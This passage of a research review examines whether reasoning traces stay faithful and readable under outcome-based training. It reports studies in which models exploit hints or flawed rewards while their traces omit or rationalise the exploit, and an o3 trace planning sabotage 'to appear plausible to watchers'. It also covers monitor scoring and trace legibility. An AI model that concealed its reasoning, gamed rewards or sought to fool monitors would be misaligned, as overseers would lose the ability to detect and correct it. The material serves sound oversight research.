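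The usual hints are also easy to use, since a model can copy a letter without any reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, but when using a hint took real computation, they wrote that computation out. A low score on the standard test therefore shows that a model can use an easy shortcut without mentioning it, not that it could carry out long reasoning without writing it down.

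### The first training curve

Chen and colleagues suspected that models omitted hints because the models made little use of their traces on easy questions. If so, training on harder tasks might make a model rely on its trace more and disclose more. To test this, they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct outcomes. At intervals during training, they ran the hint test on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

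According to Anthropic, disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one benchmark and by 41% on the other. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

Assuming the training problems contained no planted hints, the outcome filter can't have caused the rise by selecting for disclosure. Training more likely strengthened some broader habit, such as rereading the prompt, which also made mentions of hints more common. The gain would stop once that habit stopped growing. This is a conjecture, but it would also explain why later studies found that the effect varies so much with the training data.

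### Exploits that models use without mentioning them

The filter acts more directly when following the hint earns the reward. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models questions with hints to wrong answers, for instance in a snippet of grading code, and rewarded those answers. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training environments they mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. In many traces, they instead invented an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model asked what increases cancer risk argues at length for fish, the hinted option, and never mentions the hint.

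Here the filter would select against traces that name the hint if naming it sometimes led a model to reject it. Suppose 30% of traces name the hint, and half of these follow it, compared with 90% of those that don't name it. By the earlier formula, the share that name the hint would fall to 19% after one round and 12% after two. Nobody has shown that this happened in Anthropic's experiment.

Smaller models have shown similar results. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a 1-billion-weight model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO-style training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces seldom mentioned them. A 4-billion-weight model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing visible tests. It often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead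 of fixing the program, and its trace almost never mentioned this plan. The loan-approval models described earlier also learned a rule they did not give as a reason.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, compared reinforcement learning with a method that has to put what it learns into words. Prompt optimization leaves the weights alone and raises the reward by rewriting the instructions that the model receives. Their optimizer, GEPA, uses a language model to do the rewriting. They tested three tasks with flawed rewards:

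- In a version of MMLU, half of the questions had a hint to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it.
- In a task with simulated users, the reward favoured endorsing dubious beliefs, but only for users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution, and an honest criticism could lower its score.

In all three tasks, most of the optimized prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the reward at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently in their traces. One optimized prompt told the model to sort users into skeptics and believers, and to validate the believers' suspicions. The reinforcement-learning models very rarely wrote that they were treating users differently based on the users' trust.

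The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a prompt sets out a general policy while a trace deals with one case. Biddulph and Carroll also chose tasks in which a model could exploit the reward without written reasoning, where they expected traces to be least informative. In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. If a model already exploits a flaw before optimization, the optimized prompt need not mention it. Still, the difference between the methods makes sense, because reinforcement learning can store a strategy in the weights without stating it in writing, whereas prompt optimization can change behaviour only through the text of the prompt.

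### Which training data raised disclosure

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced g-mean², a score that several later papers use. Xiong and colleagues report that both this study and Anthropic's found that monitorability rose early in outcome-based training and then leveled off or declined. They used g-mean² to find out which training data produce the rise.

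In its simple form, the score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor flags from reading the traces, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor scores 0 if it flags every trace (a TNR of 0) or none (a TPR of 0). Xiong and colleagues told their monitor, a 32-billion-parameter model, to look for explicit mentions of the hint, so their score largely measures how well the traces disclose it.

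Their exact formula also allows for answers that would have matched the hint by chance. Let $p_0$ be the share of answers that match the hinted option when the prompt has no hint, and $p_1$ the share when it has one. Only a fraction $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the matching answers is due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the matching answers, then

$$\text{TPR} = \min\left(\frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1},\ 1\right), \qquad \text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}\times\text{TNR}_{\text{hint ignored}}}.$$

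For example, if $p_0$ is 10% and $p_1$ is 50%, the hint accounts for 80% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags 40% of the matching answers has a TPR of 0.5. If its two true negative rates are 0.98 and 0.92, the score is 0.47.

Xiong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding correct answers and giving a small reward for the right format. Separate runs used maths, code, science or instruction-following data, and two more used mixtures. For instruction-following data, a program checks whether a response obeys the constraints in the prompt. The table shows the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

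| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. The late gain is whatever later training added to that peak. Taking the best of several noisy measurements inflates the early gain a little, and the late gain is then measured from the inflated peak. The contrast between early and late training is therefore probably smaller than it looks, although its direction agrees with Anthropic's curve.

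The averages also don't show that some scores fell. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its score slightly on science questions and substantially on code questions and on a test of sandbagging, in which the prompt encourages the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

Instruction-following data helped even when it was added late. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three domains, then for 600 on instruction following. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without that data, and the smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. Part of the difference could come from the extra training, since these runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800. A model that has learned to work through every requirement in a prompt might well work through a hint too. But skill at following instructions did not by itself predict a high score, and instruction-following training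 made the smaller model considerably worse at other tasks.

Harder training problems did not help, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had hoped. In maths runs with the smaller model, Xiong and colleagues compared training on problems the model had solved in at least half of 16 attempts with training on problems it had solved less often. The average score was 0.39 with the easy set and 0.21 with the hard set. They think rewards on the hard set were too rare for training to settle on consistent ways of reasoning. Raising the limit on trace length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly.

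Xiong and colleagues connect the gains to two internal changes. First, the models' outputs became narrower. Checkpoints with lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.82 on medical questions for the smaller model. Second, attention shifted towards the prompt, and often away from the trace, as described earlier. All of these quantities change together over a training run, so the correlations do not establish what caused the gains.

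### How disclosure can rise while causal dependence does not

Training can make a model disclose a hint in its trace more often without changing how much its answer causally depends on the trace. Suppose a model starts each trace by restating the whole prompt, including the hint, and then takes its answer straight from the prompt. Its disclosure rate would be near 100%, but deleting the trace would not change the answer.

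Jia and colleagues separate three requirements that are easy to confuse in such cases. Sufficiency and necessity are close to the sufficiency and causal importance that Yu and colleagues measured. The third, completeness, holds if the prompt $P$ adds almost no information about the answer $A$ once the trace $C$ is known, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. The model that restates its prompt can write a trace that is sufficient and complete but not necessary.

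A trace can also carry a hint's effect without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava measured this by mixing prompts and traces. Let $x$ be the plain prompt and $c$ its trace, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted versions, and let $p_h$ be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects of the hint are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

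The direct effect is the change in $p_h$ from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is the change from keeping the plain prompt but substituting the trace that the model wrote under the hint. If $p_h$ is 10% originally, 30% with only the hinted prompt and 50% with only the hinted trace, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a nonzero indirect effect for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. These traces had shifted towards the hinted answer, much as the tone of the loan traces had shifted with nationality. The model they used to detect mentions was unreliable, but their other main results held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

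Xiong and colleagues' evidence that disclosure rose without greater dependence is less clear than their conclusion suggests. It comes mainly from the attention patterns. They also tested dependence directly by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and checking whether the answer followed. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher g-mean² scores tended to do better on this test too, but in the smaller model the relation varied by task. So disclosure and dependence may have risen together in Qwen3-4B and separately in the smaller model.

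Jia and colleagues found a similar puzzle when they compared two finished models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking the answer's access to the trace shifted the answer less in Qwen3-8B. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace, gave the opposite ranking. Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is biased. Qwen3-8B may also have really depended less on its trace, since a model can disclose a hint in its trace without relying on the trace to produce its answer.

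When a trace mentions something that influenced the answer, the mention can alert a monitor even if the model didn't need it to reach that answer. But training could easily remove such a mention, because the model would give the same answers and earn the same reward without it.

### Runs and checkpoints with different results

Disclosure does not always rise early in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints and tested it with wrong hints during training. Among answers that followed a hint, the share whose trace mentioned the hint declined as training went on. In another run, they kept the same rewards but let only the trace's token positions contribute directly to the weight updates. Accuracy was about the same, and disclosure did not decline. This suggests that the decline in the first run came partly from how ordinary training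 updates the weights, not from the reward alone.

Developers usually combine several kinds of training, so researchers cannot tell from the finished model alone which of them affected disclosure. In 2026 Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an openly documented family of models. The first had only pre-training, and each later checkpoint added one stage: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other, and finally RLVR. Dhoot put a wrong answer in a block of metadata above each of 100 questions and sampled 20 responses per question from each checkpoint.

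| Checkpoint | How often it followed the hint | Concealment among the responses that did |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 1 in 10 | Highest, mostly because of malformed traces |
| SFT | Nearly twice as often, the peak | 43%, the lowest |
| DPO | Slightly less than SFT | Above 50% |
| RLVR | The lowest | Little changed from DPO |

After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After DPO, it more often changed a number or reinterpreted the question so that the hinted answer seemed to follow. The outcome-based stage neither created this behaviour nor removed it. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar overall pattern, but all these results come from checkpoints of one model family, tested with one type of hint.

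The concealment rate can also rise without any increase in concealment. Suppose a model follows 18 of 100 hints, 8 of them silently. If training halves the number of open cases from 10 to 5 and the number of silent cases stays at 8, the rate rises from 44% to 62%. Because the test counts only answers that follow the hint, a model that learns to resist hints it has openly discussed will appear to conceal more.

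*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), another study of OLMo 3, reached a more favourable result with a different test, which measured how much a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. The score rose through post-training and, for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, was highest at the final RLVR checkpoint. The two studies do not contradict each other, because an explanation can help to predict what a model usually does and still omit a planted hint.

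Single training runs may be a poor basis for any of these conclusions. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of openness, whether a model admits that its attempted solution failed. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that already made such admissions and trained it with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, using different random seeds and rewarding only success. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, close to the starting 68%, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below.

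Changing only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding of numbers, was enough to make the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%. Similarly, the frequency of a meaningless polite phrase ended anywhere between 0 and 90% when training had not specified when to use it, but stayed almost constant when a marker in the prompt determined its use.

Filtering for correct answers can even discourage admissions of failure, since they accompany wrong answers. In a group with both successes and failures, the tokens of an admission get a negative advantage, which penalizes them. Feng and colleagues found a negative advantage in all 517 relevant groups. When they shielded admissions from this penalty in a small pilot, the admission rate rose by 19 points on average, but later experiments did not show that shielding reliably made the runs more alike.

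This result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's curve and small differences between the runs of Xiong and colleagues, although admitting a failure is different from disclosing a hint, and the spread could be narrower in much larger models. An outcome filter puts almost no constraint on this sort of behaviour, so repeating the same training could produce a quite different rate.

### Disclosure in the trace and in the final answer

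Many users see only the final answer, which usually discloses less than the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 responses in which 12 openly available reasoning models had given the hinted wrong answer and searched them for hint-related words.

| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
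| Neither | 11.8% |

The trace-only share differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The word lists included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens. Some final answers were a single letter, which left no room to disclose anything. The sample also included every response that matched the hinted wrong answer, so in some of the 11.8% the model may have made that mistake without the hint's influence. *Lie to Me*, a companion study, treats its own keyword counts as a guide to the direction and rough size of the gap, not as precise rates.

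A reading of more than 60 responses found clearer cases of misleading answers. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave reasons for one option, but its final answer defended the hinted option with a physiological explanation that was not in the trace. In another trace, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not explicitly call an option false in its final reasoning, "to avoid confusion".

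Young hypothesizes that outcome-based training causes the gap between the trace and the final answer, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not the surrounding text mentions where the answer came from. Comparing finished models can't test this. An outcome filter ignores both the trace and the explanation in the final answer, so it gives no obvious reason for the two to differ. Training on human preferences could also be the cause, since people who compare responses usually judge the final text and may prefer a clean explanation to one that cites a leaked answer key. Running the same word search on the trace and the answer at each OLMo-3 checkpoint would help show at which training stage the gap appears.

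## Whether the trace stays readable

A hint test works only if someone can follow the trace well enough to see whether it mentions the hint. Selecting traces for correct answers favours readable traces only if they reach the right answer more often than unreadable ones.

### Training for correct answers alone

The clearest controlled evidence comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first lightly fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on mathematical text, including derivations written by people, so its solutions started out easy to follow. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on grade-school maths problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. A small KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.

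Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Each judge saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback. The study collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four judges who did no better than chance. The judges were reliable on the starting model's solutions, but slower and less accurate on the trained model's. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the judges made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably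 solve, where checking matters most.

A long solution is hard to check in the 45 seconds the judges had, even if every sentence is clear, so their errors don't show whether the solutions were unclear or just long. Solving a question several ways may also have helped the model get it right, in which case some of the text that slowed the judges down contributed to the answer.

### Adding a reward for being checkable

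Kirchner and colleagues also tested a training method that rewards solutions for being easy to check. It uses two models, a "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. A round goes as follows:

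1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, in both roles.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and that no prover of the same kind can fool. The paper proves that, in an idealised game, such a verifier is possible if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so training can only approximate that result.

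The prover's reward explains part of how the method behaves. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of all the samples drawn for the same question and role. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover gets +0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average, and −0.5 for an incorrect one with the same score. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1. The rule therefore prioritises convincing the verifier over being correct. A variant that prioritised correctness worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that its helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

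Over successive rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end these were as legible as the starting model's. But OpenAI reports that the method produced only half the gain in the prover's accuracy that came from training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Some of it may come from their reward, which penalizes correct solutions that a small verifier scores low. The helpful prover's accuracy also dropped at the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover.

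The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when pre-training the verifier took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to pre-train the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, the prover wrote filler such as "Let us help better comprehend about some concepts", and answered a question about a man's age with "385 dollars". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. These results all come from one set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

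Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might shrink if one model reasoned freely and another turned its reasoning into a clear proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by first training a solver for correctness, then a "translator" that puts the solver's solutions into a checkable form. The translation helps a reader check the answer, but it is less useful for noticing misconduct, because it can be a valid proof and still leave out a hint or intention that shaped the original trace.

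### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the repairs in R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes outcome-based training on a much larger scale. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a base model never fine-tuned on reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers and the right format, in which markers separate the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. But the traces were often hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

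The KL penalty did not prevent this. DeepSeek replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty limited how fast the wording could change but not how far it could move from the original.

DeepSeek made several changes to get readable traces from its next model, R1. One was a language-consistency reward, which it added directly to the other rewards:

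$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every trace has the right format. A correct trace with 80% of its words in English then gets 1.8, and an incorrect trace entirely in English gets 1.0, so correctness matters more than language. But when all eight traces in a group are correct, they differ only in language, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If seven traces are entirely in English and the eighth is 90% English, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same penalty if the traces differed only in correctness and it were the only wrong one.

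DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The model's traces gradually became less consistent in language without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model scored about the same in maths and slightly lower in coding. The drop is weak evidence that switching languages helps a model reason, because it was small and came from one small model. The reward counts words regardless of meaning, so a string of random English words would get full marks.

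DeepSeek also started R1's training from readable examples. It sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote them, following examples that human annotators had put into a natural, conversational style, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. In its paper, DeepSeek says the motive was mainly product-driven and acknowledges that such a style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

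After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled new traces from the model and kept only the correct ones. Because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", it also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples for fine-tuning. A second stage of reinforcement learning again used the language reward, but traces still mixed languages when the prompts were in several languages.

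R1's training selected for readable traces at nearly every stage, so R1 can't show what an outcome filter does by itself. R1-Zero is the better test. Its traces became less readable, switching between English and Chinese, but a bilingual reader may still be able to follow them, which makes this a milder problem than a private code.

### The dispute over R1's illegible traces

Jose (2025) compared 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a reasoning model from the Qwen family) often lapsed into nonsense phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces were less legible on harder questions and, within the same training approach, in larger models.

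R1 is openly available, so many companies host their own copies. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to these hosts, and the main R1 results came from a host called Targon. nostalgebraist (2026) had often used R1 without seeing such illegible text and suspected that Targon's copy was badly configured. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of Jose's code with another host, Novita. The rerun used 100 GPQA questions without their answer options and took three samples per question. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility.

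| | Targon (original run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. GPT-4o cited chemical notation, repetition and clumsy phrasing as problems in the three that scored 5. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored R1's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

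Targon, the host that produced the strange text, gave less accurate answers than Novita, which is evidence against the text being an efficient private language. On the questions where Targon's original traces were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. That gap is probably somewhat inflated, because choosing questions by Targon's worst traces also selects for cases where Targon was unlucky. Targon also did worse over all 100 questions, a comparison that avoids this selection bias.

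Jose described the final answers as coherent, which fits the hosting explanation less well, because a faulty copy should garble them too, as nostalgebraist has seen happen. But the answers are much shorter than the traces, so a fault has fewer chances to appear in them. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can settle the question by comparing both hosts with an official copy.

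Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that GPT-4o's judgments were too harsh on some traces that were legible but hard to follow. In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 result. The abstract on the conference's website still lists R1 among the models that often produce illegible traces.

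The rerun did not test QwQ or R1-Zero, so the results for those models stand, but with less support than before. Jose thinks the Qwen findings may depend less on the host, but is not confident. Jose also still sees some evidence that models use illegible text, because cutting traces at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%. But the cut also removes any readable steps that come later, so it does not isolate the effect of the illegible ones.

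In another of Jose's tests, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legible traces were hardly more likely to be correct than illegible ones overall. If that holds, an outcome filter would neither remove nor promote illegible traces. But legible traces were clearly more likely to be correct on some questions and clearly less likely on others, so the effect of training could depend on which questions a developer uses.

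### The vocabulary of o3

The strangest well-documented traces come from OpenAI's o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces samples from safety tests, including the string "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Other passages are nearly normal but use a word in a private sense. In one, o3 plans to sabotage a task and adds the goal "to appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" apparently means people who might read its trace. On science puzzles, "marinade" appeared about 8,300 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary human text.

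One explanation is that the model compresses its reasoning into a denser language because this helps it solve problems. Another is that the words serve no purpose, like the vestigial text described earlier, and training reinforced them along with the good reasoning around them. A comment on 1a3orn's essay quotes a Meta paper describing this. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later, when some gibberish traces succeeded and training reinforced them.

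Other explanations fall between these two. Jose suggested in the same discussion that strange words could help the model without meaning anything, because each extra token gives the network another pass in which to compute. Filler could also push a failed line of thought further back in the text and make room for a new one. In one sample, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", then reviewed where it was and moved towards an answer.

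The wording may also drift randomly, without any benefit to the model, much as speech changes in an isolated community. 1a3orn also thinks deliberate concealment is unlikely. A model that was hiding its thoughts should use odd words most when it expects people to read its reasoning. But "marinade" was slightly less common in alignment tests than on science puzzles, appearing in the alignment tests at about 6,900 times its ordinary rate.

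These explanations make different predictions, most of which 1a3orn sets out:

| Explanation | If the odd words were removed | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | Accuracy should fall a great deal | Word frequencies should follow the pattern found in human languages |
| Idle by-product | Accuracy should fall slightly or not at all | The words should have little effect on later tokens |
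| Clearing the context | Accuracy should fall somewhat | The words should come in long blocks, and be rarer in models that can use tools |
| Random drift | Ordinary words should work just as well | Penalising odd language should cost nothing |

Outside researchers cannot run these tests on o3 because OpenAI withholds its raw traces, and evidence from other models is indirect. 1a3orn takes the small drop in performance from penalising odd language as a sign that drift does not fully explain it, and DeepSeek's coding result is an example of such a drop. The compression explanation also has a problem, since repeating a word many times in a row does not save space. Even text that looks like shorthand may not use fewer tokens. An informal analysis of DeepSeek-V3.2 found that it abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with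 the words written out. The model seems to have been imitating people's hurried notes.

The repeated strings and the private meanings may have different causes. OpenAI has since released samples from versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training, a stage that included fine-tuning on traces. These samples apparently lack the long runs of repeated words, but some ordinary words had already taken on new meanings. If so, the private meanings arose during outcome-based training, and safety training later made the repetition much worse. A poor starting point could also have contributed, since reinforcement learning mostly amplifies habits a model already has, and a model can inherit odd vocabulary by training on an earlier model's traces.

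### Whether drift is the default

Researchers who read many traces disagree about whether outcome-based training normally makes them less readable. Those who think it does can point to separate projects: R1-Zero, the early versions of o3, Meta's gibberish and the correctness-only model in the prover-verifier study. In each case, the text got worse when the reward didn't depend on it. DeepSeek's test of the language reward is especially useful because it compared the same model with and without the reward. The problem may persist in newer models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5, although the foreign words often made sense in context.

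Sceptics reply that o3 is the exception. Traces from Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and other families read much more like ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. The sceptics argue that a model that starts with clear traces and is trained well is unlikely to drift away from human language, because it already uses it well. They regard o3's repetitions as a flaw that better training would remove, possibly improving accuracy too.

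The two sides may be arguing partly about different things. The more modest claim is that familiar words slowly take on meanings an outsider would miss, as they do in someone's private notes. This is enough to mislead a reader, and it is harder to notice than nonsense. Few people on either side expect the stronger version, in which the trace becomes a wholly new language.

Comparing companies' models can't show whether outcome training keeps traces readable, because a readable trace could come from outcome training that left the text alone or from other training that tidied it up. DeepSeek described its repairs in detail, but most developers disclose much less, and Anthropic has said that rewards in some of its training runs reached the traces. If OpenAI's safety training did make o3's traces harder to read, then training on traces doesn't always improve them. And if people who expect traces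 to drift away from readable language attribute every readable model to hidden training, no such model could count against their view. The best test would be to train several copies of one base model on outcomes alone, with traces that differ in clarity at the start, and have people read the traces at regular intervals.

The evidence so far supports only the limited conclusion that outcome-based training can make traces less readable, as it did in several runs where developers did not try to shape the text. How much readability declines seems to depend on the starting text, the length of training and whatever else the developer rewards.

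### Legibility to weaker models

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested legibility by giving weaker models incomplete traces and measuring how well those models could finish the task, which the paper calls transfer utility. The study covered about 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, on MATH, GPQA and logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

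GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility, while QwQ and OpenReasoning ranked high on that measure with accuracies of only 51% and 58%. More accurate models tended to have less useful traces (rank correlation −0.39). The correlation is moderate, so high accuracy does not seem to require an opaque trace.

Length had a stronger association, at +0.68. GPT-OSS-120B writes condensed traces, while Kimi-K2 and R1 write some of the longest. A long trace may help a weak model because each step is easier to follow, or because it contains more of the work. QwQ did well here, although Jose had rated it as often illegible. Both results could be right, because GPT-4o judged how the text read, whereas transfer utility depends on whether another model can continue from it.

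Roytburg and colleagues then had weak models act as monitors and judge whether complete traces were correct. In maths, the monitors did better with traces from models that had high transfer utility. The table gives mean F1 scores, which combine the share of a monitor's flags that were right with the share of faulty traces it caught.

| Model that wrote the traces | With an inserted error | With the model's own errors |
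|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.832 | 0.470 |

The smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.630 on its own errors, so its mistakes were easier to catch than those of the larger GPT-OSS model. On GPQA, transfer utility no longer helped predict the monitors' performance once the researchers controlled for length. A small model without the relevant chemistry knowledge can't check a chemistry claim, even if the trace presents it clearly.

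Scores from three widely used reward models were almost unrelated to transfer utility when all the answers were correct. Adding one of these models to the outcome reward would therefore not necessarily produce traces that weaker models can use. The study involved no human readers. It also compared finished models that differed in much more than their outcome training, so it can't show how the differences in their traces arose.

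Monitors that look for particular behaviour may work better. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Such a monitor would detect o3's plan from the remark about "watchers", even if it could not interpret the words "marinade" and "illusions".

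## Loss of variety when a model trains on its own filtered output

Random drift is one proposed explanation for o3's odd vocabulary, and research on model collapse describes how such drift can arise. Model collapse is the loss of variety or accuracy when models train repeatedly on data from earlier models. Filtering traces by outcome changes this process only for features that affect whether a trace passes the filter.

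### Collapse without a filter

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Variety is lost mainly because every training set is finite. Suppose a phrase appears in one trace out of 1,000, and the next training set contains 1,000 traces. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, a model that copied the set exactly would never write the phrase again. A phrase that appears in one trace out of ten is almost certain to be in the next training set.

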